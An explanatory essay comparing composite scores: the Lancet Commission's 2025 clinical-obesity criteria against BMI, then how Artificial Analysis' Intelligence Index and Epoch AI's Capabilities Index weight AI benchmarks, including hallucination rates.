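In 2023 delegates of the American Medical Association adopted a policy on BMI, accepting that it correlates well with fat mass in the general population but saying it predicts less well for individuals. They advised doctors to use it with other valid measures, such as waist circumference, body composition, visceral fat (the fat around the internal organs) and metabolic factors, and said that BMI should not be the sole reason for denying a patient insurance cover. Doctors still have to decide which measurements to take and in what order.

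A commission of 58 experts set up with the journal *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* proposed an order in January 2025. Rubino, Cummings and colleagues (2025), in *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity*, describe the procedure, which 76 organizations have endorsed:

1. Use BMI as a screen, to pick out people who may have excess fat.
2. Confirm the excess fat in one of three ways: a direct measurement such as DXA or impedance, a high BMI plus at least one high waist measure, or at least two high waist measures at any BMI. The waist measures are circumference, waist-to-hip ratio and waist-to-height ratio. Above a BMI of 40, doctors can assume excess fat without checking.
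3. Look for harm that the fat has already done, using the patient's history, a physical examination and blood tests. The Commission lists 18 criteria for adults, including raised blood pressure, interrupted breathing during sleep, severe knee or hip pain with stiffness, and difficulty with daily activities such as bathing or dressing.
4. Diagnose clinical obesity if the patient meets at least one of the 18 criteria, and preclinical obesity if the patient meets none.

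Clinical obesity counts as a disease, and the Commission recommends timely treatment for it. People with preclinical obesity get counselling and monitoring, but generally do not need drugs or surgery unless their individual risk is high or losing fat would help with other treatment, such as a transplant.

The procedure has two tests, one for excess fat and one for harm to health. A patient with excess fat but healthy organs has preclinical obesity, whether their BMI is 38 or 45. Some of the 18 criteria are stricter than others. Raised blood pressure is enough by itself, but a metabolic problem counts only if the patient has high blood sugar, high triglycerides (a type of blood fat) and low HDL cholesterol together.

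The Commission wanted to avoid declaring people ill based on size alone. If a high BMI were itself a disease, 30% to 40% of the population of some countries would have it. Only about a third of the commissioners initially supported calling obesity a disease, while more than half thought it was a risk factor and only sometimes a disease.

### The case for BMI on its own

Confirming excess fat is worthwhile if many people with a high BMI don't have it. Aryee and colleagues (2025) found very few such people in *Prevalence of obesity with and without confirmation of excess adiposity among US adults*. They used data on 2,225 adults aged 20 to 59 from the 2017–2018 US national health survey, which included DXA scans. By BMI alone, 39.7% had obesity, with a cut-off of 27.5 for Asian adults and 30 for everyone else. Of these, 98.4% also had a large waist or a high body fat percentage. The figure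 was 97% for men and 99.9% for women, and at least 97% in every age and ethnic group.

This is a good answer to the most common complaint about BMI, that it labels muscular people as fat. Aryee and colleagues accept that athletes may need a further check but point out that very few people are athletes. The physician Thomas Schwenk, commenting on the study, concluded that measuring waists or ordering scans to confirm obesity appears unnecessary in routine practice.

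The 98.4% is a positive predictive value, which can be high even when sensitivity is low, as data from the same round of the survey show. epocrates' *BMI, waist measures best recent obesity criteria* (2026) summarizes a study by Visaria and colleagues of 1,900 adults in the same age range. The study defined excess fat as at least 25% of body weight in men and 35% in women, measured by DXA, and BMI alone identified only 51.3% of the people who had it.

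Aryee and colleagues could not have found these missed cases. As Lin and colleagues point out, they counted excess fat as confirmed only in people whose BMI was already high, so nobody with a lower BMI could qualify. (Lin and colleagues call the 98.4% a sensitivity, which it is not, but their criticism of the design holds.)

The 98.4% also depends on a confirmation test that is easy to pass. When Lin and colleagues used DXA alone, with stricter cut-offs of 30% fat for men and 42% for women, BMI's positive predictive value was only 67.0%. Requiring a high waist measurement as well as a BMI of 30 did not change the results, because practically everyone with a BMI that high also has a large waist. Many people whose waist measurements confirmed obesity therefore had less body fat on their scans than the stricter cut-offs required.

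Neither study covers anyone aged 60 or over. BMI may be less reliable in that group, since the Korean data suggest it loses more information about fat and muscle in old age.

### Why the new criteria count so many more people

Other researchers have applied the full definition, including the route that ignores BMI.

| Study | Adults | Obesity by BMI | Obesity by the new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
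| Aryee and colleagues | 2,225 | 39.7% | 39.1% |
| Fourman and colleagues | 301,026 | 42.9% | 68.6% |
| Al-Roub and colleagues | 14,414 | 39.9% | 75.2% |

*Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort* (Fourman, Awwad and colleagues, 2025) studied volunteers in a large American research programme. *Body Mass Index and Anthropometric Criteria to Assess Obesity* (Al-Roub, Malik and colleagues, 2025) used the national health survey from 2017 to 2023. Aryee and colleagues checked only people with a high BMI, so the 39.1% in the first row could not have been higher than 39.7%.

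In Fourman and colleagues' figures, the increase comes from allowing two high waist measures to count at any BMI, which added 78,047 people, or 25.9% of the sample. Requiring a high waist measure removed 678 people with a high BMI, or 0.2%. The new total is therefore 42.9 − 0.2 + 25.9 = 68.6%. Most of the added people were overweight by BMI, but 22% had a normal BMI or were underweight.

When people can qualify in any one of several ways, each extra way can add people but never remove them, so the total depends heavily on the threshold that is easiest to meet. In the national survey, 80.0% of adults had a waist of more than half their height, and 73.1% had a high waist-to-hip ratio. At least 53.1% of adults (80.0 + 73.1 − 100) therefore had both, which is enough to count as having obesity at any BMI.

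Al-Roub and colleagues also tried a waist-to-height cut-off of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and obesity prevalence fell from 75.2% to 58.4%. In a population of about 238 million adults, that change reclassifies roughly 40 million people. The Commission had called for more research on the 0.5 cut-off. At 0.5, nine in ten people in their sixties have obesity, and Al-Roub and colleagues argue that older people need different thresholds.

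Requiring two waist measures instead of one may make no difference. In Lin and colleagues' data, nearly everyone with a large waist circumference also had a waist of more than half their height, so requiring both gave a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 66.8%, almost the same as using waist circumference alone.

The 18 criteria for clinical obesity work in a similar way. If each problem affected 5% of people for reasons unrelated to fat, and the problems occurred independently, the share of people with at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Real illnesses tend to occur in the same people, so the true share would be lower, but still well above 5%. The Commission guards against this by requiring that excess fat caused the problem. A doctor can try to judge that for a patient, but a researcher with survey data usually knows only that someone has a large waist and a problem such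 as high blood pressure.

This is one reason to be cautious about a surprising result. HealthDay's *High Prevalence of Clinical Obesity Seen Even With Normal BMI* (2026) and ACDIS's *New obesity criteria would capture over a quarter of U.S. adults* report on a study by Elhence, Lee and colleagues of 5,642 adults in the national survey. After statistical adjustment, 26.1% of people with a normal BMI had clinical obesity, compared with 50.3% of overweight people and 85.3% of those in the highest BMI class.

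Fourman and colleagues found clinical obesity in only 10.3% of people with a normal BMI. They relied partly on medical records from a single year, so they would have missed unrecorded problems. But the gap between studies begins earlier, when researchers confirm excess fat. Only 22.6% of Fourman and colleagues' normal-weight participants had excess fat by waist measures, while Al-Roub and colleagues found it in 38.5% of adults with a BMI under 25. Researchers still disagree widely about how many people of normal weight meet the criteria.

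### Whether the added people are at risk

The people whom BMI would have missed do seem less healthy than people without obesity. After adjusting for age, sex and race, Fourman and colleagues found that this group had 1.76 times the odds of organ dysfunction or physical limitation that people without obesity had. For people with both a high BMI and a high waist measure, the odds were 3.31 times as high. *Study Indicates Dramatic Increase in Percentage of U.S. Adults*, from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where most of the team work, reports that the people BMI would have missed also had higher risks of diabetes, cardiovascular disease and death.

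Over a median of four years, people in the study with clinical obesity developed diabetes at 6.11 times the rate of people with neither obesity nor organ dysfunction, and died at 2.71 times the rate. These ratios combine the effect of excess fat with the effect of already being ill. The figures for preclinical obesity separate these effects better, because nobody in either group had organ dysfunction at the start. People with preclinical obesity developed diabetes at 3.32 times the rate of the comparison group and had heart attacks, strokes or heart failure at 1.40 times the rate. But many of them had a high BMI, so these figures do not show the risk specifically for the people the new definition adds.

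The European Association for the Study of Obesity has proposed its own framework, which combines BMI with other measures and existing illnesses. I.M. Matters' *Two new studies look at how to classify obesity* (2025) reports that the framework moves one in five overweight adults into the obesity category, but that these adults had a similar risk of death to people with normal weight. The framework selects a different group from the Commission's, and a higher risk of diabetes may not lead to earlier death within the span of a study.

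Nobody yet knows whether diagnosing these people makes them healthier. According to epocrates, the Commission's definition rests on expert opinion and has not been validated against health outcomes. Elhence, Lee and colleagues say future studies must find out whether screening with it improves health or mainly adds overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

Some of the added people are false positives. In Visaria and colleagues' comparison with DXA, the full definition had 87.7% sensitivity and 70.7% specificity. A simpler rule, which flags anyone with a high BMI or a large waist, had 74.0% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity. If 50 of 100 adults had excess fat, the full definition would find 44 of them and wrongly flag 15 others, while the simpler rule would find 37 and wrongly flag 5. Visaria and colleagues recommend the simpler rule, or waist circumference alone, for decisions about individual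 patients.

The new categories could also change who gets treated. American guidelines generally allow weight-loss drugs for people with a BMI of 30, or of 27 with a related condition such as high blood pressure. Of the 128,314 people in Fourman and colleagues' sample with both a high BMI and a high waist measure, 56,857 had no organ dysfunction. They would have preclinical obesity, for which the Commission does not generally recommend drugs. Another 37,193 people, whose BMI was too low for the traditional diagnosis, would have clinical obesity. *Defining disease or delaying care* (2026) calls for policies to keep the new categories from unintentionally restricting care. Dunkel (2025), in *New Obesity Definitions*, compares the wider definition to a larger warning zone around a wildfire, which can leave each house less safe unless those in charge direct resources to where the risk is greatest.

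### Screening first, then measuring what would change treatment

It is practical to screen everyone cheaply and take further measurements only where the result could change what the doctor does. A scan to confirm excess fat would waste money above a BMI of 40, and between 30 and 40 it would rarely change the conclusion except in athletes and other very muscular patients. Tests of organ function are more useful at these BMIs, because nearly half of the people with a high BMI in Fourman and colleagues' sample had no organ dysfunction.

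Measuring fat is more informative in overweight people than in people with obesity. *Excess Adiposity Without Obesity in a High-Risk Population* found that waist circumference was enough to confirm excess fat at a BMI of 30 or more, but that DXA was important for identifying which overweight people had it. The same researchers consider DXA impractical for screening whole populations.

A second measurement can correct a false alarm, but it cannot help people the screen missed. A screen therefore needs high sensitivity, which a BMI cut-off of 30 lacks. By the older American figures for men, lowering the cut-off from 30 to 25.8 would send about 51 men in 100 for a second measurement instead of 19, and would find 34 of the 44 with excess fat instead of 16. Finding those 18 additional men would take 32 more measurements, which may be reasonable with a tape measure but expensive with a scan.

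A health ministry that only wants to track a trend in obesity can skip the second step. *Beyond BMI* found that obesity in the United States rose between 1999 and 2023 by both BMI and the new criteria, with the BMI figure rising from 31.3% to 42.9%.

Even a low BMI cut-off combined with a waist measurement would miss some patients, such as many of the Korean men with excess fat and little muscle. If a doctor suspects that an older patient has lost muscle, impedance or DXA is worth using even when BMI and waist size look normal.

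## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: knowledge and guessing in one average

A company choosing an AI model often starts from a single published number, as a doctor often starts from a patient's BMI. One such number is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models independently of the companies that build them. Version 5.0.1, the current version in late November 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories. Each category counts for 25%.

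| Category | Test | What models have to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete tasks from multi-week business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept the change | 15% |
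| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out scientific research workflows | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts, and decline when they don't know | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard questions in many subjects | 10% |

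In its methodology, Artificial Analysis calls the index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence" for comparing models. It accepts that the index "may not apply directly to every use case", but is confident that no other existing metric is a more useful synthesis. The tests are mostly in English and mostly text. The firm measures other languages, speech and visual reasoning separately.

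### What a guess costs

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Models answer without tools such as web search, and they can decline to answer. The index includes two results from this test. Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, has a weight of 10%. One minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of those it did not answer correctly.

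Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In the index, this gap of 55 percentage points lowers the score of the model that guesses more by 55 × 0.05 = 2.75 points. Accuracy has twice the weight, so a model could make up the difference by answering another 27.5% of the questions correctly.

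Artificial Analysis replaced many of the test's questions in October, so the comparison is fair only if both rates come from the same version. They almost certainly do, because the article with the 59% names version 1.1, and the 4% appeared the day after the index switched to that version. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), also gives 4% for Argon, and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives 4.2% on version 1.1 but attributes it to Carbon, probably by mistake.

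A user cares less about either figure than about how many wrong answers they will get, which depends on both:

share of wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Here are two hypothetical models with those hallucination rates and with accuracies 27.5 points apart:

| Per 1,000 questions | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 42.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% |
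| Right answers | 700 | 425 |
| Wrong answers | 177 | 23 |
| Declined | 123 | 552 |
| Contribution to the index | 9.05 points | 9.05 points |

Both models get the same number of points from this test, but the first gives nearly eight times as many wrong answers. The second is not necessarily better, since it leaves more than half of the questions unanswered. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one −c, and a declined question 0. The first model is then worth 700 − 177c and the second 425 − 23c, so the first is better if c is below about 1.8. The value of c might be close to zero for someone looking for ideas to check later, but it could be 100 for a pharmacist checking a dose.

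A high hallucination rate is also less harmful in a model that knows a lot. If a model answered 95% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 59% of the rest, it would give 30 wrong answers per 1,000, close to the cautious model's 23. These figures apply to hard questions, because Artificial Analysis removed those that most models could already answer. Users who ask easier questions, or whose model can search the web, should see fewer errors.

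Even with a weight of 5%, a drop in guessing can account for a noticeable part of a model's progress. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher on the index than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51%, which was worth about two of the six points. Those rates come from the older version of the test, so the later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that OpenAI's models have started guessing more.

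### Similar totals, different strengths

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has a total of 26.0. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculates category scores from the separate test results, and he gives the model 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. He warns against rebuilding the total from these four figures, because Artificial Analysis freezes one of the inputs when it adds a model to the index, while the version of that input on its website can change later.

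The raw category scores are not directly comparable, because some tests are harder than others. It is better to compare them with the highest score any model had on each test when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on October 27. Combining those top scores with the same weights gives about 62 for knowledge work, 54 for coding and 67 for science. Mistral Large 4 reaches about two thirds of that level in knowledge work, a third in coding and a fifth in science. A firm that wants help with spreadsheets and memos could reasonably consider the model, but a physics laboratory should not.

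Differences like this also exist near the top. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were one point apart:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 60 | 59 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% |
| Coding Agent Index | 59 | 62 |

The Coding Agent Index is a separate composite for which Artificial Analysis runs each model inside a coding tool. When Google released Carbon in October, the model ranked first on four of the nine tests in the main index, including AA-Omniscience and Terminal-Bench-Science, but did not lead in coding or knowledge work.

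AA-Omniscience's net score, which adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, makes it possible to estimate how many wrong answers each model would give. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 at the launch of version 5. If right and wrong answers count equally, a model with a hallucination rate of 50% needs an accuracy of about 65% to score 48, and about 17% of its answers are wrong. Carbon then took first place on the test, so its net score must have been at least 48. With a hallucination rate of 11%, that requires an accuracy of at least 53%, which leaves at most about 5% wrong answers. Carbon is the better choice for factual questions when nobody will check every answer, and Opus 5.5 is better for writing software.

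At a weight of 5%, the gap in hallucination rates is worth 1.95 index points, nearly twice Carbon's lead. If Artificial Analysis had left guessing out of the index, Opus 5.5 would have been ahead. That difference is small next to the 26 points that separated Opus 5.5 from the best open-weight models at the launch, but it is enough to decide the order at the top.

Other near-ties hide less. At the launch of version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, with these results on some of the tests:

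| Test | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (132 tasks) | 46% | 42% | About 5 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (70 tasks) | 59% | 63% | About 3 tasks |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (40 problems) | 61% | 72% | About 4 problems |
| HLE-Diamond, reasoning (500 questions) | 78% | 78% | None |
| HLE-Diamond, knowledge (500 questions) | 58% | 50% | 40 questions |

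Opus 5.5 looks better for coding and GPT-6 Astra for science, but both comparisons rest on a handful of tasks, and a different set could easily reverse the order. Astra's CritPt result also comes from a lower effort setting than its other scores. The most reliable difference is in knowledge, a gap of 40 questions out of 500. For many buyers the price would matter more, because Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task in the index and GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24.

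### Gates inside the tests

The index is a compensatory score, but some of its component tests contain gates. In AutomationBench-AA, a model works on 657 business tasks in simulated apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives to achieve and guardrails not to break. A model that completes four of five objectives normally scores 80% on the task, but it gets zero if it breaks any guardrail.

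FrontierCode 2.0 similarly gives a code change zero if it fails any check that would stop a maintainer from accepting it, or if the model looked up the solution. In both Terminal-Bench tests, a model passes a task only if its work passes every check. GDP.pdf counts an answer only if it meets every criterion. These five tests make up half of the index.

Such rules can change a score greatly. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 in only 34% of its attempts (0.92¹³). The best result at the launch of version 5 was 33%. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, so the leading model may have met fewer than 92% of the criteria, but its answers were still much closer to complete than a reader would guess from a score of 33%.

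However, these gates apply to each task separately. A model that breaks a guardrail in one task out of ten loses at most ten points on AutomationBench-AA and half a point on the index, and it can make up the loss with higher scores elsewhere. A company that cannot accept a 10% rate of broken guardrails has to set its own limit.

### How a new version changes the ranking

Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index three times between early September and late October 2026. It had good reason to, because leading models had reached the top of some older tests, which no longer separated them, and developers can tune models to public questions. When it launched version 4.2 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent model launches, but that models were now improving too fast to wait. Tests with private questions or answers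 rose from 20% of the index to 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5.

The changes shifted the scores of models that had stayed the same. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon the same score as GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks later, their scores were seven points apart.

| Model | Late September | Version 5.0, October 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
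| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 |

Argon went from one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol to five points behind. About 65% of the weight in version 5 is on tests that Artificial Analysis had just added or revised, so the two columns largely measure different things. Coding's weight also rose from 20% to 25% of the total, which may have hurt Argon, since Google's models have historically been weaker at coding.

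Models with downloadable weights lost even more ground. The gap between the best such model and the leader grew from three points in the previous version to 12 in version 5. The best in version 5 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its developer had not yet released the weights.

Not every update has this effect. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, the largest change was 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top. The ranking therefore changed much less when the firm changed how it graded answers than when it changed the tests. A lead of two or three points may reflect only which tests the index used that month, and a score is hard to interpret without a version number.

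### Different weights for different professions

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for six professional fields, which mostly reuse the main index's tests with different weights. Only the engineering index gives any weight to the coding and science tests that make up half of the main index. A law firm that relies on the main index is therefore choosing a model partly by how well the model solves physics problems.

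The profession-specific indexes treat guessing very differently. The last column of this table shows how much more field knowledge a model with a 59% hallucination rate would need to match one with a 4% rate, if the two were otherwise equal.

| Index | Weight of knowledge | Weight of not hallucinating | Extra accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main index | 10% | 5% | 27.5 points |
| Legal | 30% | 15% | 27.5 points |
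| Finance and accounting | 25% | 15% | 33 points |
| Healthcare and medical | 25% | 10% | 22 points |
| Strategy and operations | 25% | 5% | 11 points |
| Engineering | 30% | None | None |
| Economics | 30% | None | None |

In the legal index, the gap between the two hallucination rates is worth 8.25 points instead of 2.75, so guessing matters more relative to tasks such as reading contracts. But knowledge also counts three times as much, so extra legal knowledge offsets guessing at exactly the same rate as in the main index. A wrong dose can kill someone, yet in healthcare it takes less knowledge to offset the same amount of guessing than in the main index.

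This may be because Artificial Analysis weights each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in the field. Frequency is a sensible guide to how much a capability contributes to the work, but not to how much damage a mistake does. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations, errors that knowing more law would not have offset, and the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against them.

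Artificial Analysis already handles this differently in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 legal tasks from 24 practice areas. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. The test is not part of the legal index, so a law firm would do well to look at both.

### The index as a first filter

Defenders of the index can reply that it hides nothing. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the profession-specific indexes and the individual tests below the total, including one minus the hallucination rate. This is an important difference from BMI, because a doctor who wants to separate fat from muscle needs a scan or a tape measure, while someone choosing an AI model only has to scroll down.

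Buyers also need a way to shortlist models. In early September the firm's charts offered 643 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* page, and no company can study that many profiles. The total works well for ruling out models that are far behind, because a large gap usually appears on many tests at once, as it would if a general factor explained most of the results. In October, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. DeepSeek's model was also behind by 18 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and by 46 on Terminal-Bench-Science.

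A strict cut-off on the total score works less well. When version 5 launched, the nine tests had six different leaders. A buyer who kept only models within five points of the top total would have dropped Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Gemini 4 Argon, which was first on AutomationBench-AA and hardly ever guessed. A closer look at the remaining models cannot bring back those already removed, just as further checks on patients with a BMI of 30 or more cannot bring back those screened out for being below 30. A company that wants reliable facts could instead set a maximum hallucination rate, then rank the models that meet it by the index for its field.

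A company should also check which effort setting the score belongs to. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, where each task cost about a tenth as much. If a company chooses the model for its score of 58 but runs it at low effort to save money, the score that applies is one point below that of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same developer, at maximum effort.

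## The Epoch Capabilities Index: the case for one general score

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its Intelligence Index and runs models on the same nine tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates one score per model from whatever test results exist, so it can compare models that were never run on the same test. Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes it, likens it to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

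### How the index estimates capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model gets one number, its capability, and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. Together they predict the model's score on the benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and e is about 2.718. The formula gives an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The score approaches 100% as C rises above D, and 0% as C falls below it. On a benchmark with a high slope, a small difference in capability makes a large difference to the score.

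WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so its predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) = 1 / 1.202, or 83%. GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, should score 93%. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score 18% and GPT-5 84%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on WinoGrande and 66 on the harder benchmark.

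In practice, researchers know the scores and have to calculate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty for extreme values.

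The method depends on models that have taken more than one test. If several models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. A model that has taken only the new test can then go on the same scale as one that has taken only the old test. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the tests.

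The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, which is why Ho and colleagues fixed WinoGrande at 0. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score of 174 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another model's score.

### Estimated weights and chosen weights

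In this index, a benchmark's influence on a model's score depends on how quickly the predicted result changes with capability, not on a weight set by hand. That rate is α × p × (1 − p), where α is the benchmark's slope and p is the predicted score as a fraction. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, an extra 0.1 units of capability adds 7.5 points to a predicted score of 50% but only 1.4 points to a predicted score of 95%. A benchmark that a model has nearly mastered therefore has little effect on that model's capability estimate, although it may count heavily for a weaker model.

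This avoids one problem with the Intelligence Index, where replacing old tests with harder ones moved some models' scores several points apart. Epoch AI can add a hard benchmark and keep the easy ones. Adding one may still shift existing scores, but usually only slightly.

But someone has to choose the benchmarks, and that choice affects the weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The index is still a compensatory score, since good results in coding can make up for poor results with images. Most of its benchmarks measure only the share of tasks a model gets right, so a wrong guess scores the same as declining to answer.

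### Evidence for a general factor

One score can summarize many benchmarks only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which measure how similar the order of the models is on two benchmarks. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73 (the description of the method on the same page gives 15 benchmarks). It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore typically almost as good a guide to its rank in a different category as in the same one.

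If two rankings correlate at 0.68, their average correlates with each of them at 0.92. BMI correlates with fat mass index at about 0.9 among Korean men in their forties, a group where BMI works fairly well, so a general AI score tracks its parts about as closely as BMI tracks fat in that group.

Epoch AI also found that its index's correlations with the individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. A plain average of 15 rankings that all correlated with one another at 0.73 would correlate with each of them at 0.86.

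Principal component analysis is another way to look for a general factor. Each model can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with its mathematics score along the bottom and its coding score up the side. If models that are good at one are usually good at the other, the dots form a long, narrow cloud that rises to the right. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. The second is at right angles to it and measures how far a model lies to either side, as it would if it coded better than its mathematics score suggested. With 30 benchmarks the graph has 30 dimensions, and each further component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

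In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied this analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive, so a better result on any of the benchmarks raises a model's score on that component. The weights were also fairly even, with the twelve largest ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

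The first component explains half of the variance, which is less than the correlations might suggest. If many benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.73, it would explain nearly three quarters. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because Burnham used only benchmarks created since 2023 and had to estimate missing results from those of similar models.

Ho and colleagues tested how well the single score reproduced individual results. On average, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on benchmarks with more than 25. The researchers had used these same scores to fit the index, so some agreement is to be expected.

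A harder test of the index is predicting something that is not among its inputs. The evaluation organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that the model has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough results for the same test was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models.

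Combining benchmarks also gives some protection against developers who train for a particular test. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that developers report publicly and from benchmarks that they do not. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, which is less than three months of progress at the recent pace, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

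### What the general score leaves out

Burnham's second component shows where models with similar general ability differ. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What models have to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carry out office tasks in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer through its screen | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer through its screen | +0.35 |
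| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict from a picture how objects will move | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model that ranks high on this component is better at long practical tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than you would expect from its general ability. The five highest-ranked models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Models can therefore have similar profiles at very different levels of general ability.

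Burnham compared the size of each component with the components that appear in random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline and the rest were consistent with noise. The second component could be partly accidental, but it fits what Anthropic was known to be working on. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in individual benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Both analyses use essentially the same data, so Ho and colleagues' results do not independently confirm Burnham's.

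Burnham offers two explanations for the strong first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

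Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, and AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialized systems at many language tasks. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, although that training might improve other skills too.

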